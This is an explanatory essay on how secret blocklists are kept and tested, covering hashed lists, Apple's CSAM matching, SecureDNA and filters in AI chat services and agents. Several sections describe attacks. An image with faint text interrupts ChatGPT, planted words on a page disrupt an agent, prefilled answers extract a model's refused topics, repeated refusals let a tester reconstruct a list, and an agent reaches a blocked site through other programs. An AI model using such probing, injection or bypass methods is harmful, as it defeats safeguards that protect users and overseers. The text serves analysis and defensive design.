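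When someone opens the site whose number is 9, the tablet disguises the number by raising it to a random power, say the fifth (9⁵ → 8). It sends 8 to the federation's server, which applies the key (8³ → 6) and sends back 6. The tablet then raises 6 to the ninth power, which in this arithmetic undoes the fifth, and gets 16. That number is on its list, so the tablet blocks the site.

The server received only the number 8. 4⁷ and 13² also leave a remainder of 8, so the tablet could equally have been checking either of the other two sites. Cryptographers call this oblivious hashing because the server applies its key to an input it can't identify. In this example, anyone could find the key by trying a few small numbers, but real systems use numbers far too large for that to work.

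Google's *Private Set Membership* describes the same blinding step and, for long lists, sorts the keyed hashes into buckets by their first few digits. A device that reveals the right bucket can skip the rest of the list, but it also reveals a little about the item. In *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023) consider even such partial leaks unacceptable for services that promise end-to-end encryption.

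Oblivious hashing prevents a player from decoding the list, but the player can still probe it by checking one site after another. If the federation allows each tablet 1,000 checks a day, trying all 271 million domains takes about 740 years, compared with 27 seconds for the plain hashes. But a player with 100,000 well-chosen candidates needs only 100 days, or ten days with ten tablets. Probing is also harder to spot than it was at BT, where staff could have searched the logs for customers scanning the filter, because the federation can count a player's checks but can't read them.

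### Apple hides the verdict

In August 2021 Apple announced a system for finding known child abuse images among the photos customers upload to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple planned to build the list of known images into the operating system of every iPhone. The list consisted of perceptual hashes, which stay the same if someone resizes or crops an image, and Apple would encrypt them with a key kept on its servers.

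Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes the design as a new variant of private set intersection, a family of methods for finding what two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Before uploading a photo, the phone would combine the photo's hash with the corresponding entry in the encrypted list. It would use the result to lock a small file, called a safety voucher, and upload the voucher with the photo. Apple's key could unlock the voucher only if the photo and the entry had the same hash, and the phone could not tell whether they did.

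Each matching voucher would also hold one share of a second key, which protected a low-resolution copy of the photo. Apple could assemble that key only after an account exceeded a threshold, initially 30 matches. Phones would mix in some fake matches so that Apple could not count the real ones below the threshold. Once an account exceeded it, Apple's staff would look at the copies. If they confirmed that the images showed abuse, they would disable the account and report it.

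The threshold was meant to protect people from false matches. Apple (2021) found three false matches in a test on 100 million harmless photos. Apple assumed a much higher rate of one in a million and chose a threshold that should wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion.

Apple hid the matches from the phone to stop people from probing the list. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) explains that a user who knew even the number of matches could add test images and see whether the number changed. Hiding matches fully prevents the kind of probing that Clayton and Nikki did, but few blocklists can do this, because users notice when a filter refuses to open a page. Apple could hide matches because its system was meant to report people instead of blocking anything.

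Someone still had to learn whether a photo matched the list, and in this design Apple did. The danger was now that Apple could probe its customers' photos. By adding a lawful image to the list, it could in principle find out who had copies. Goel, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *PICS*, say many critics feared that Apple might use different lists for different customers to learn about their legitimate photos.

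### Why Apple gave up the plan

Apple conceded that it could not inspect the list. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is the only non-governmental organisation that may legally hold the images, so Apple would have received the hashes without seeing the images behind them. In its security review, Apple assumed that some hashes might come from other images, either by mistake or because someone had pressured the organisation supplying them.

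Campaign groups worried that a government would force Apple to look for other material. According to Educated Guesswork, Apple's main answer was to use only hashes that at least two child safety organisations in different jurisdictions had supplied independently, so a single government could not add an image through an organisation it controlled. Apple also promised that every customer would get the same list. It would publish a fingerprint of the encrypted list for users to compare with the one on their phones, and let outside auditors confirm that it had built the list only from hashes the organisations had in common.

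These were serious safeguards, and much more than the Australian or German regulators had offered. But an auditor could confirm only that Apple had combined the hashes correctly, not that they came from abuse images. Two friendly governments could still have agreed to add other images. Apple's reviewers would probably have noticed if the photos reaching them showed a protest, but this safeguard depended on Apple refusing a government's orders, and critics doubted that it would.

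Apple had postponed the system by 4 September 2021, according to a note in *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*, and later dropped it. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the worldwide controversy. In August 2023 Apple gave a child safety group reasons for dropping it that were much like its critics' objections, including that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Nobody had broken the list's encryption, and better encryption would not have fixed the problems that ended the plan.

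Pressure for such systems has continued. IWF's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* argues that as more platforms adopt end-to-end encryption, they stop checking content against lists of known abuse images.

### Proving things about a secret list

Kulshrestha and Mayer had earlier designed a matching system. With Scheffler, they then tried to answer the complaint that the public had to take such lists on trust. Their paper, *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), presents cryptographic methods that let the public verify three things without seeing the hashes.

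In the first method, outside groups certify that they approve the list, so users have to rely on those groups rather than on the company's word.

The second lets the company prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list. If people fear that a government has added a famous protest photograph, the company can show that the photograph is not there. This is the most useful of the three for checking for censorship, but it covers only images that somebody thinks to ask about. If the company had to answer for any image, people could also use the proofs to find out what is on the list, because a failure to produce one would reveal a match, just as an AI agent's refusal might. The company therefore needs a rule about which images it will answer for.

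The third method ensures that users eventually hear about false matches. Without it, someone whose holiday photos matched by accident might never find out that strangers had looked at them.

Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't fully establish whether a list is sound or whether the company is running the system it describes. Their methods would have addressed some objections to Apple's plan, but not the objection to searching people's photos at all.

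Thomas and colleagues at Google designed a system for blocking items instead of reporting them. The organisation that lists an item signs the entry, and the signature is encrypted so that a device can read it only when it encounters that item. A person whose device blocks a page therefore gets proof of who listed it, which they can take to a judge or a journalist. If the signature is missing, the device ignores the entry. A public log records each version of the list, so that a company can't quietly give one country a different one. Auditors with special access can see the original material.

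A system like this would have given the Australian dental practice proof that it was listed, but only if its staff had tried to open their own website through the filter. Anyone who uses such proof to complain also reveals that they had the item. This hardly matters for a web page, but few people would want to contest an entry on a list of abuse images.

Because the device receives the result of each check, its user can also probe the list. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a criminal who runs fake bank pages and poses as an ordinary user to find out which of them are already on the list. The researchers take no position on whether anyone should build the system.

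They also compared eight earlier designs, including Apple's, and concluded that none proved who had listed an item, that everyone had the same list, or that an auditor could reconstruct the list. This seems a bit harsh on Apple, whose published fingerprint of the list was meant to let users check that they had the same one as everyone else.

Goel and colleagues strengthen that kind of fingerprint. In their system, a company publishes a 32-byte commitment to its list, then must prove during every check that it has added nothing for that check. For lists of about 65,000 to 17 million items, the whole process was only 1.2 to 2 times slower than an ordinary private comparison. The proofs are easy to get wrong, and Goel and colleagues had to replace part of an earlier version because it did not reliably check one party's list.

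A commitment ties a company to one list, but the company can still commit to a list that wrongly includes a protest photo. Whether the entries are correct depends on the people who judge the material. For abuse images, these are mostly analysts at national hotlines, who evaluate millions of reports a year, according to *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026).

### SecureDNA splits the key

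Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, many of which check the orders against lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. SecureDNA, a free screening system that the foundation of the same name launched in late 2022, is designed to keep both the order and the list secret during this check. The order may be a trade secret, and the list could guide someone looking for a weapon or show them how to get an order past the screening.

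In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explain that ordinary hashes would protect neither the DNA orders nor the list, because the system compares pieces of DNA short enough for a computer to guess. If the DNA company and the operator of the list shared a key, each could still decode what the other sends.

SecureDNA therefore gives the key to separate keyservers. The company's software cuts an order into pieces, disguises each one and sends them to the keyservers, which apply the key. The software then removes the disguise and sends the resulting hashes to a database server, which reports whether any match the list. The keyservers never receive the list or the undisguised order, and the database server stores only keyed hashes that it can't decode.

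With a single keyserver, a thief who stole the key could decode everything, and a breakdown would stop screening everywhere. The system therefore splits the key among several servers. The published example uses five, any three of which can do the work. The method is similar to hiding a number as the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis and giving each server one point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two, so the shares from two servers reveal nothing about the key. The three servers never have to reassemble the key. Each applies its share to the disguised piece, and the company's software combines the replies.

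The system also changes the key regularly, for instance every two weeks. A thief has to break into three servers within the same period, because shares from different periods can't be combined.

In the system that Baum and colleagues tested, every entry was already a publicly known hazard, and staff followed the news and scientific literature to keep the list up to date. Their statement that "by design, no one" knows the full list in readable form describes an ambition more than that system. They hope that scientists who spot a new danger will one day be able to add it to the screening while telling at most one approved curator. Listing it publicly would make the threat credible to people who had never considered it, a harm that Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

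### Customers who test the list

Customers have to learn whether the company will make the DNA they ordered, so SecureDNA can't hide the verdict as Apple planned to. For publicly known hazards, it even shows which part of the order matched. This helps an honest researcher understand a refusal and gives a tester little information that is not already in the literature. For a secret entry, the same explanation would reveal what the system was meant to protect.

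The keyservers can therefore cap the number of pieces they process at what real DNA production could plausibly require. The system also records how many matches each DNA company or machine produces, and with which public hazards, because an unusual pattern may mean that someone is testing the list. In a trial on more than 67 million letters of DNA from real orders, SecureDNA would have refused 0.41% of the genes, so a source that regularly gets refusals should stand out.

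Some laboratories have good reasons to order material on the list. A biosafety officer can give them an exemption token, a signed file naming what they may order. To confirm who is ordering, the system also requires the researcher to use a physical security key or a one-time code, and it notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact.

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined how well these limits held up. The reviewers did not break the cryptography, but they found that the servers could not verify who was sending them queries, although the designers had intended both sides to identify themselves. Someone who had already taken over one of the system's own servers could have sent queries in a DNA company's name to get round its limit. The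 reviewers built a working demonstration, reported the flaw to the SecureDNA team and rated the risk as low. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixes the flaw.

The team told the reviewers that its main defence against people testing the list was monitoring by automatic alerts, unpublished software and staff who could cut off an offender. The public description of the system did not mention this, so outsiders can check the mathematics but not the main defence. Keeping the monitoring rules private makes it harder for a tester to stay just below the limits, but it also means that customers and governments have to take another secret on trust.

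The team also said that keeping the list secret was not very important, because public documents already describe most known hazards, and that secrecy mattered mainly for the few new ones. Sherman and colleagues disagreed. They thought it important to hide which variants of a hazard the list covered, because knowing this would help someone avoid detection. They also pointed out that a much simpler system would do if the list could be public. Both positions are reasonable, but the team's weakens the case for such a complex system today. The customers' privacy is a better justification, and the reviewers had the impression that the team cared about it most.

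The screening has no effect on a company that does not use it or ignores the result. Baum and colleagues want governments to make screening compulsory, and the database server can give companies signed proof that they screened an order against a particular version of the list. This makes the companies accountable to regulators but does not let anyone else check the list.

### Showing the data to some people

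Private membership tests suit people who need only a yes or a no, but researchers who want to improve the screening need to see the dangerous data itself. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) describes such a case. The researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA companies' screening software missed them. They worked with the companies in confidence to improve the software, and published only after the companies had widely adopted the changes.

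Publishing the full data and code would have helped other scientists check the work, but might also have helped someone repeat the evasion. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a compromise in which an independent non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Applicants state their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

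The scheme also allows IBBIS to release material once the risk has fallen, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft's researchers gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme indefinitely. The outdated entries on the Danish and German lists suggest that such plans are worth making.

Unlike the Australian tribunal and the Cologne court, a private scheme can consider who is applying and why, and can impose conditions. That also gives its committee a lot of power over who may check published science. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, biologists have long argued about withholding results, because open discussion and independent replication are central to their work.

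Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, warned against using biosecurity as an excuse not to share new methods. They preferred to keep records of all the DNA that companies make, which might deter misuse and would help investigators trace it. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI instead recommends restricting the tools themselves according to their risk, and argues that managed access also allows oversight of how people use them. The two approaches are compatible for data that would be dangerous in only a few hands, but they differ on how much data belongs in that category.

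Tiered access also brings back the oldest weakness of secret lists, because an approved researcher has a readable copy that no query limit or split key protects. The confidentiality agreement makes a deliberate leak punishable, but does little if someone breaks into the researcher's computer. IBBIS can reduce this risk by approving few people and giving each of them only the tier they need, but then fewer people can find mistakes.

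## 2024–2026: Hidden lists in AI systems

IBBIS decides which people may see dangerous data. Developers of AI agents, programs that search the web and carry out tasks for users, must similarly decide what their software may read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents relevant to biological weapons from the training text of several language models. The models largely did not relearn the subject, even after further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. But they could still use the missing information when it was supplied to them, for instance by a search tool. A developer that has kept dangerous knowledge out of a model may therefore also want a list of sources that agents using the model must not open.

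### Where a list can take effect

A developer can apply a list at four points, and users are much more likely to notice it at some than at others.

| Place | What the list removes | What a user may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Documents the model would have learned from | Gaps that look like ordinary ignorance |
| Search results | Addresses the search tool would have returned | Almost nothing, since a missing page looks like one that ranked too low |
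| Page opening | Pages the agent tries to read | An error or a refusal, if the agent mentions it |
| Final answer | Names, phrases or subjects in the text | A refusal, an interruption or a vague reply |

*Page opening* is the closest equivalent to the filters of earlier decades, because the agent requests a particular address and either gets the page or does not. But unlike someone using an ordinary filter, an agent's user may see only the finished answer and not the failed request. If the agent could not open one of ten pages, it may just write its answer from the other nine.

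*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) makes a related distinction between "hard censorship", an explicit refusal or an entirely off-topic reply, and "soft censorship", an answer that silently leaves something out. A single user can notice hard censorship, but soft censorship usually shows up only when answers are compared. The paper looks for it by analysing how different models describe well-known political figures in several languages.

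### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT noticed that it stopped with an error message when it was about to write the name David Mayer. People tried other names and soon found more with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Several of these men had a reason to object to what ChatGPT wrote about them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely described him as guilty in a bribery case he had helped expose. Turley, an American law professor, had complained publicly about an accusation ChatGPT had invented. Scorza was on the board of Italy's data protection authority, which had temporarily banned ChatGPT. Zittrain and Faber fit the pattern less well, as neither had a known dispute with the company.

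OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name and that it was working on a fix. ChatGPT could soon write that name, but for a while it still broke off at several others. The explanation confirmed that OpenAI had a tool for stopping particular names, but left out how many it stopped and how a name got onto the list. Programmers who used OpenAI's models directly had no trouble with the names, so the filter was evidently part of the chat service and not something the models had learned.

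Once users had a few entries, they could guess others by thinking of people who had quarrelled with OpenAI. There are far fewer such people than registered domains. A name on the list did not help anyone find dangerous material, but it suggested that the person might have made a complaint, which some people would prefer to keep private.

The filter also affected everyone else who shared one of the names, and it let outsiders interfere with ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer known for testing language models, showed that Mayer's name in faint lettering in an image could interrupt a session. Anyone can do the same to an agent with this kind of filter by putting blocked words on a page it has to read.

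### Chinese chat services

Users found ChatGPT's filter by accident. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) looked for such filters systematically in five services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. Chinese regulations forbid AI services from generating certain political content, and training a model to decline a subject does not always work, so the researchers expected companies to add separate filters.

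They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries. In March 2025 their software typed every query into each service five times, starting a new chat each time, and recorded the data passing between the browser and the service. They needed these recordings because a filter's intervention can look the same on screen as a refusal by the model. DeepSeek, for example, gave no warning when it rejected a question outright.

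The services blocked queries at three stages. Some rejected the question immediately, some stopped after searching the web, and all sometimes cut off the model's answer partway through.

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao rejected a question at the first stage, it did so in all five runs. Rejections were just as consistent in an earlier test from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Baidu-Chat rejected only one question at this stage and otherwise at least began the steps of a web search.

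Blocks on answers were much less consistent. In 349 cases a service blocked the answer to a query at least once, but it did so every time in only 29 of them (8%). This makes sense because the first filter checks the same question in every run, while the model writes a new answer each time, and only some answers contain something the second filter blocks. A tester can therefore learn a lot from a single attempt if the service rejects the question immediately, but a service that answers once may still block a later attempt.

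Services blocked answers more regularly when a correct answer had to include something sensitive. DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of the five runs in each language. Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the service replaced the answer with a content warning after sending it to the browser. Someone compiling a list from the blocked questions would have included this harmless question about a head of state, even though the answer had triggered the filter.

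All five companies had to follow the same regulations, but they blocked very different numbers of queries. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao only 14. This suggests that each company decided for itself how to comply, so a list reconstructed from one service would be a poor guide to what another blocks.

Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each rejected exactly the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Two questions that all four consistent services rejected in both scripts were about the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square and the meaning of "May 35th", a way of referring to 4 June without naming the date.

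The later a filter acted, the more data had already reached the user's computer. When DeepSeek or Qwen cut off an answer, the text already received was on average nearly as long as a complete answer. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. When a service stopped after its search, the links from that search had already arrived.

Those links also show that the companies were not simply applying the national list of blocked websites. Each service's most frequently returned domains, 33 in all, included seven that were inaccessible in mainland China, among them Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. Queries that led to these sites were not especially likely to be stopped after the search. The results might differ for users inside China, since the researchers connected from abroad.

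### Recovering topics from refusals

A filter needs a list or a set of rules, but a model that has learned to decline certain subjects may have no list that anyone could leak. The nearest equivalent is the set of examples its developer trained it on, which most companies keep secret. Rager, Wendler and colleagues tried to work out from a model's behaviour which subjects it had learned to decline (*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, 2025).

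Their program writes the first words of the model's answer, so that the model continues with a list of subjects it treats as forbidden. After removing duplicates, the program has the model write six requests for each subject and then tries them. If the model declines to write or answer at least half, the program counts the subject as refused and uses it to look for related ones. FilteredWeb had searched for blocked websites in much the same way, using each blocked page to find others.

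The separate check matters because a model's account of its own restrictions may be wrong. An early version, which asked the model for its opinion of each subject, found refusals on obvious topics such as fraud. But it missed cases where the model refused because of the kind of request, such as a question about its personal preferences.

To measure how much the program could recover, Rager and colleagues tested it on Tulu-3-8B, whose restrictions were already known because its developers had published its safety training data. The data covers 36 topics, and the program found 30 of them according to the paper's detailed results, or 31 according to its summary. Asking the model directly what it would not discuss found 28 and took fewer prompts, so the program was barely worth the extra prompts on this model.

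The program was much more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that DeepSeek had trained to reason through problems. Direct questions did not reveal the model's restrictions on Chinese politics, but the program found that it refused to discuss Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, protests, the Chinese political system and several other sensitive subjects. The original Llama answered questions on these subjects, and so did Claude-Haiku-3.5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The refusals therefore probably came from DeepSeek's additional training.

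DeepSeek-R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in a sample of 300 responses, half of them refusals, the reasoning was missing from 96% of the refusals. It was also missing from many ordinary short answers and from some longer ones that repeated the Chinese government's position. Missing reasoning therefore hints that the model has learned a set response, but a user who relied on this sign would often be wrong.

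The search company Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its political restrictions, and tests before its release had found no censorship. Rager and colleagues confirmed this for the full version, but found that a version compressed to use less memory refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics. A Perplexity engineer told them that the company's public service was running the compressed version, and Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

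Nobody at Perplexity had decided to block those subjects. A list of a model's refusals can therefore include restrictions its developer does not know about. Rager and colleagues say their method can't tell deliberate refusals from accidental ones. The method also works only when the tester can write the beginning of the model's answer, which most of the popular commercial services did not allow.

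All four of these larger models refused requests in a category the researchers called "Weapons and Explosives". Developers say openly that their models should not help people make weapons, so this category is hardly a secret. It is also far less specific than a blocklist entry, because it names a subject but no website or paper about it.

### What Anthropic says about its agents

Lists of addresses do exist for agents. Anthropic sells a tool that lets programmers have its Claude models read web pages. According to the company's *Web fetch tool* documentation, they can specify domains that Claude may open or domains that it must never open. If a request fails, the tool returns a code giving the reason. One code, `url_not_allowed`, means that "domain filtering rules and model restrictions" have blocked the address. Another, `url_not_accessible`, means that the page failed to load.

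The separate codes help a programmer find out why an agent is not working, but the code for a block does not show whose rule caused it. It covers both the programmer's own settings and restrictions attached to the model, and the page does not explain what those restrictions are. A later Japanese edition of Anthropic's *web fetch tool* adds that the settings of the customer's organisation can also cause this error.

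That edition also explains that Claude receives the error and continues working. So whether the product's user learns about the block depends on what Claude writes and how the programmer designed the product.

The tool also has a restriction that does not involve a list of dangerous sites. Claude may open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or a search result. This is meant to make it harder for a malicious page to trick Claude into sending private data to an outsider, hidden in a new address.

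Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the customer's own computer, but Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* states that the agent's page-reading tool contacts one of Anthropic's servers for a "domain safety check". It does this even if the customer runs Claude through another company's cloud service. This resembles the central server that Skala recommended after decoding Cyber Patrol, because customers do not appear to receive a file that they could take apart. The disadvantage is that the server presumably receives the name of the domain the agent is about to visit, which is the kind of disclosure that oblivious hashing was designed to prevent.

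Customers can turn the domain check off in their settings, which suggests that it is mainly meant to protect them from harmful sites rather than to stop them from reading about weapons.

Anthropic's guide to the tools in Claude Code describes searching and opening pages as separate steps. The search tool returns titles and addresses, and Claude can exclude domains from a particular search. Another tool then reads the pages. In the mode that most sessions start in, a classifier, a program that judges each request to open a page, can block it. A block does not show that the site is on a list, and the classifier might allow the same page for another task.

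The same guide describes an ordinary reason for missing information. For most pages, Claude sends a question to a second model, which reads the page and replies, instead of reading the full text itself, so its answer can omit anything it did not ask about. A user who notices that an agent has left out part of a page therefore has little reason to suspect a filter, though the user can check Claude's question and the reply in the terminal.

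These blocks also apply only to particular tools. Anthropic warns that an agent with permission to run other programs may use them to reach a site that its page-reading tool is not allowed to open. An organisation that wants to keep agents away from a site has to restrict those programs too. Otherwise, a user can learn from one tool's refusal that the site is listed, while the agent can still reach it through another program.

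Anthropic has also published a few categories of blocked sites, but not the sites themselves. When it announced a test version of Claude for the Chrome browser in August 2025, it said it had blocked high-risk categories such as financial services, adult content and pirated content. Customers can use these categories to tell roughly what will not work, but a tester learns very little from them, since anyone could already look up the names of thousands of banks.

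None of these pages mentions a list of sources that might help someone make a weapon, and no other developer is known to have publicly disclosed one. This is only weak evidence that no such list exists. A company that had one might stay silent for the reasons the Australian regulator gave in 2002, and the phrase "model restrictions" could cover many things. But a company could also use a classifier, instead of a list, to judge what an agent reads or writes.

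### Collections that researchers hold back

Some safety researchers have already had to decide whether to publish collections of dangerous texts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) created *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measures how much a model knows about subjects relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They also wanted to test "unlearning", further training meant to remove such knowledge, so they needed texts representing what the model should forget and others representing the ordinary knowledge of biology and computing it should keep.

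They removed the most sensitive questions and published the rest, along with the texts about computing and general biology. Researchers had to request access to the biology papers that the model was meant to forget.

Those papers came from the scientific literature, so publishing the collection would have been dangerous mainly because it singled them out, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. A list of the titles alone would carry much of that danger. The collection is therefore the closest known equivalent to a blocklist of weapons-relevant sources, although the researchers made it to train models, not to block agents.

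Withholding it hinders other researchers, who need to know what the model was supposed to forget to judge whether unlearning removes the right knowledge. Access on request reduces this problem but has the same weakness as IBBIS's tiers.

O'Brien and colleagues faced a similar choice with the filter for their training data, which searched documents for terms on a keyword blocklist and then used a classifier to judge the flagged documents. They published the trained models and explained how the filter worked. Other developers can copy the two-stage design and choose their own terms, so the method can spread without everyone sharing one list.

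A reader would also learn less from a keyword list of this kind than from the WMDP papers, because the list consists of technical terms and the reader would still need to find useful documents containing them. But someone could use the list to work out which words to keep out of a document so that it gets past the filter. Sherman and colleagues had the same concern about SecureDNA's list.

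## Can an agent's refusals reveal a list of weapons-relevant sources?

Outsiders have no known list of weapons-relevant sources to test. But computer scientists have studied the general problem since the 1980s, mostly with databases that refuse some questions to protect a secret, and have found that a refusal can reveal the secret.

### A refusal that answers the question

Suppose a database holds three secret numbers. It returns the largest number in any group a user asks about, unless the answer would reveal one of the three. The user asks for the largest of all three and gets 9, which could be any of them. The user then asks for the largest of the first two. If that is also 9, the database can safely answer, because the 9 could be either number. If it is lower, the third number must be 9, so the database refuses. This is the only possible reason for refusing, so a user who knows the rule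 learns from the refusal that the third number is 9.

A refusal can reveal even more than this. Shmatikov's lecture *Query Auditing* gives an example in which a user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. The database refuses because the answer would reveal the other two. That would happen only if all three numbers were 5, so the user now knows the entire database from one answer and one refusal.

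The lecture gives a remedy from Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim's 2005 paper *Simulatable Auditing*. The database must decide whether to refuse based only on what the user already knows, not on the secret numbers. The user could then predict the refusal, and so learns nothing from it. In the first example, the user knows that the largest of the three numbers is 9. A lower answer to the second question is possible and would reveal the third number, so the database refuses whatever the true answer is. This protects the secret, but the database also refuses when the true answer is 9, which would be harmless to reveal.

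*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead proposes working out what each refusal has revealed and taking that into account when judging the next question. An agent's developer could similarly track how much each customer has learned from refusals. But this record would be incomplete if one person used several logins or if customers shared what they had learned.

The 2005 remedy is hard to apply to an agent with a secret blocklist, because the agent can't follow the list without looking at it. It could instead follow a public rule, such as refusing every site in a named category, and its refusals would then reveal nothing new. But if it opens unlisted sites and visibly refuses listed ones, its behaviour must reveal some of the list, and the developer can only control how much.

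### Refusing more often, or lying

In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert discuss a secret that is sensitive in only one direction. A database of job applicants must not reveal that a particular person has cancer, but it may reveal that someone is healthy. If it refuses to say whether someone has cancer only when the answer is "yes", every refusal reveals that the person has cancer. It therefore has to refuse some questions about healthy people too. Biskup and Weibert prove that their method adds as few of these extra refusals as possible, assuming the user knows both the rules and what kind of fact is secret.

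A blocklist is one-sided in the same way, since learning that an ordinary site is not on it does no harm. To keep the listed sites secret, an agent has to refuse some unlisted ones.

They also show that "I don't know" can be an unsafe reply, because it rules out other explanations. If an agent honestly reports that a page failed to load, it reveals that it tried to open the page, which it would not have done if the page were listed. Anthropic's separate error codes for blocked and unreachable pages would therefore help someone testing a list.

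The database could lie instead of refusing. *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* (Biskup, 2016) compares the two approaches using the health record of a patient called Lisa. The user knows that a broken arm means a reduced workload and a broken leg means high costs, but must not find out that Lisa has both a reduced workload and high costs. The database confirms that her arm is broken. If the user then asks about her leg, a database that refuses will do so whether or not the leg is broken, because it checks what either answer would reveal. A database that lies says the leg is not broken.

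An agent that lies about its blocklist must keep its answers consistent. If someone already knows that at least one of two sites is on the list, denying both exposes the lie. Biskup's rule for lying therefore protects each secret and also the statement that at least one of them is true. He also describes a combined method, in which the database lies when the lie would be harmless and refuses only when both the truth and the lie would reveal a secret.

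Lies about web pages are especially easy to catch, because anyone can open the page in an ordinary browser. Biskup and Weibert add that if a system sometimes refuses but never lies, the answers it does give are reliable, which matters in a hospital. It would also matter to scientists using an agent.

### Neither confirm nor deny

US government agencies face the same problem when they answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. As the Office of Government Information Services (2024) explains, an agency that withholds a record normally cites an exemption, which confirms that the record exists. If the record's existence is itself secret, the agency can refuse to confirm or deny it. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship whose ties to the CIA were the subject of a 1976 court case.

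Refusing to confirm or deny works only if the agency does it consistently. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) gives the example of an agency that receives ten requests for investigation files on named people. If the agency answers the first nine with "no records" and then refuses to confirm or deny the tenth, it reveals that the tenth file exists. It therefore has to give the same refusal to all ten, even though it could truthfully answer "no records" to nine of them.

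The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press counted more than 2,700 of these evasive replies from the National Security Agency over five fiscal years, just over half of all those it found. The true total across all agencies must be higher, because the count lacked figures from the CIA and the FBI.

Congress decided in 1986 that agencies should not have to rely on Glomar responses, which neither confirm nor deny that records exist, to protect certain law enforcement records. Someone who suspects that the police are investigating them might request their own file to find out. To hide the few real investigations, an agency would have to give a Glomar response to everyone who asked about themselves. A criminal gang could also make a suspected informer sign a privacy waiver and then request the informer's records, leaving the agency with no privacy grounds for a Glomar response. The Department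 of Justice's *Implementing FOIA's Statutory Exclusion Provisions* describes how the law now lets agencies treat such records as if the Freedom of Information Act did not cover them. If an agency has no other records, it may reply that there are none "responsive to your FOIA request".

An agent does something similar if it leaves a listed page out of its search results without comment. The department later added two safeguards that a developer could copy. Agencies that might hold excluded records include a standard notice in every reply, saying that the law excludes some records and that the notice does not mean any exist in this case. Each agency also reports annually how often it used the exclusions. In the 2011 fiscal year, the total was fewer than 178 out of 631,424 requests. These figures show that the practice is rare without identifying any request, but they can't show whether the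 agencies used it correctly.

### Two hundred spoiler sites

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the agent also refuses sources that aren't on the list. Suppose a film club gives its members an agent that must not open 200 websites known for giving away endings. One member collects 100,000 film sites, including all 200, and asks the agent to open each one. It refuses every listed site and 1% of the others, which it refuses for ordinary reasons such as a malware warning or a copyright problem. It gives the same message for every refusal.

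The ordinary refusals come to 99,800 × 0.01 = 998, so the member sees 1,198 refusals in all. The chance that a refused site is on the list is

200 ÷ 1,198 ≈ 17%,

compared with 0.2% for a site picked at random from the 100,000. The member still can't say which sites are listed, but needs to look at only about six refused sites for each real entry, instead of 500. The member also knows that none of the 98,802 sites the agent opened are on the list.

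The agent is 100 times as likely to refuse a listed site as an unlisted one, so each refusal makes the odds that a site is listed 100 times higher. How useful that is depends on the odds beforehand. If the member had started with ten million web pages on every subject, with the same 200 entries among them, the agent would refuse about 100,200 pages, and only 0.2% of those would be on the list. Refusals therefore reveal most to someone who can already narrow down the candidates. Any film fan can do that for a spoiler list, but doing it for a list of technical papers takes some knowledge of the subject.

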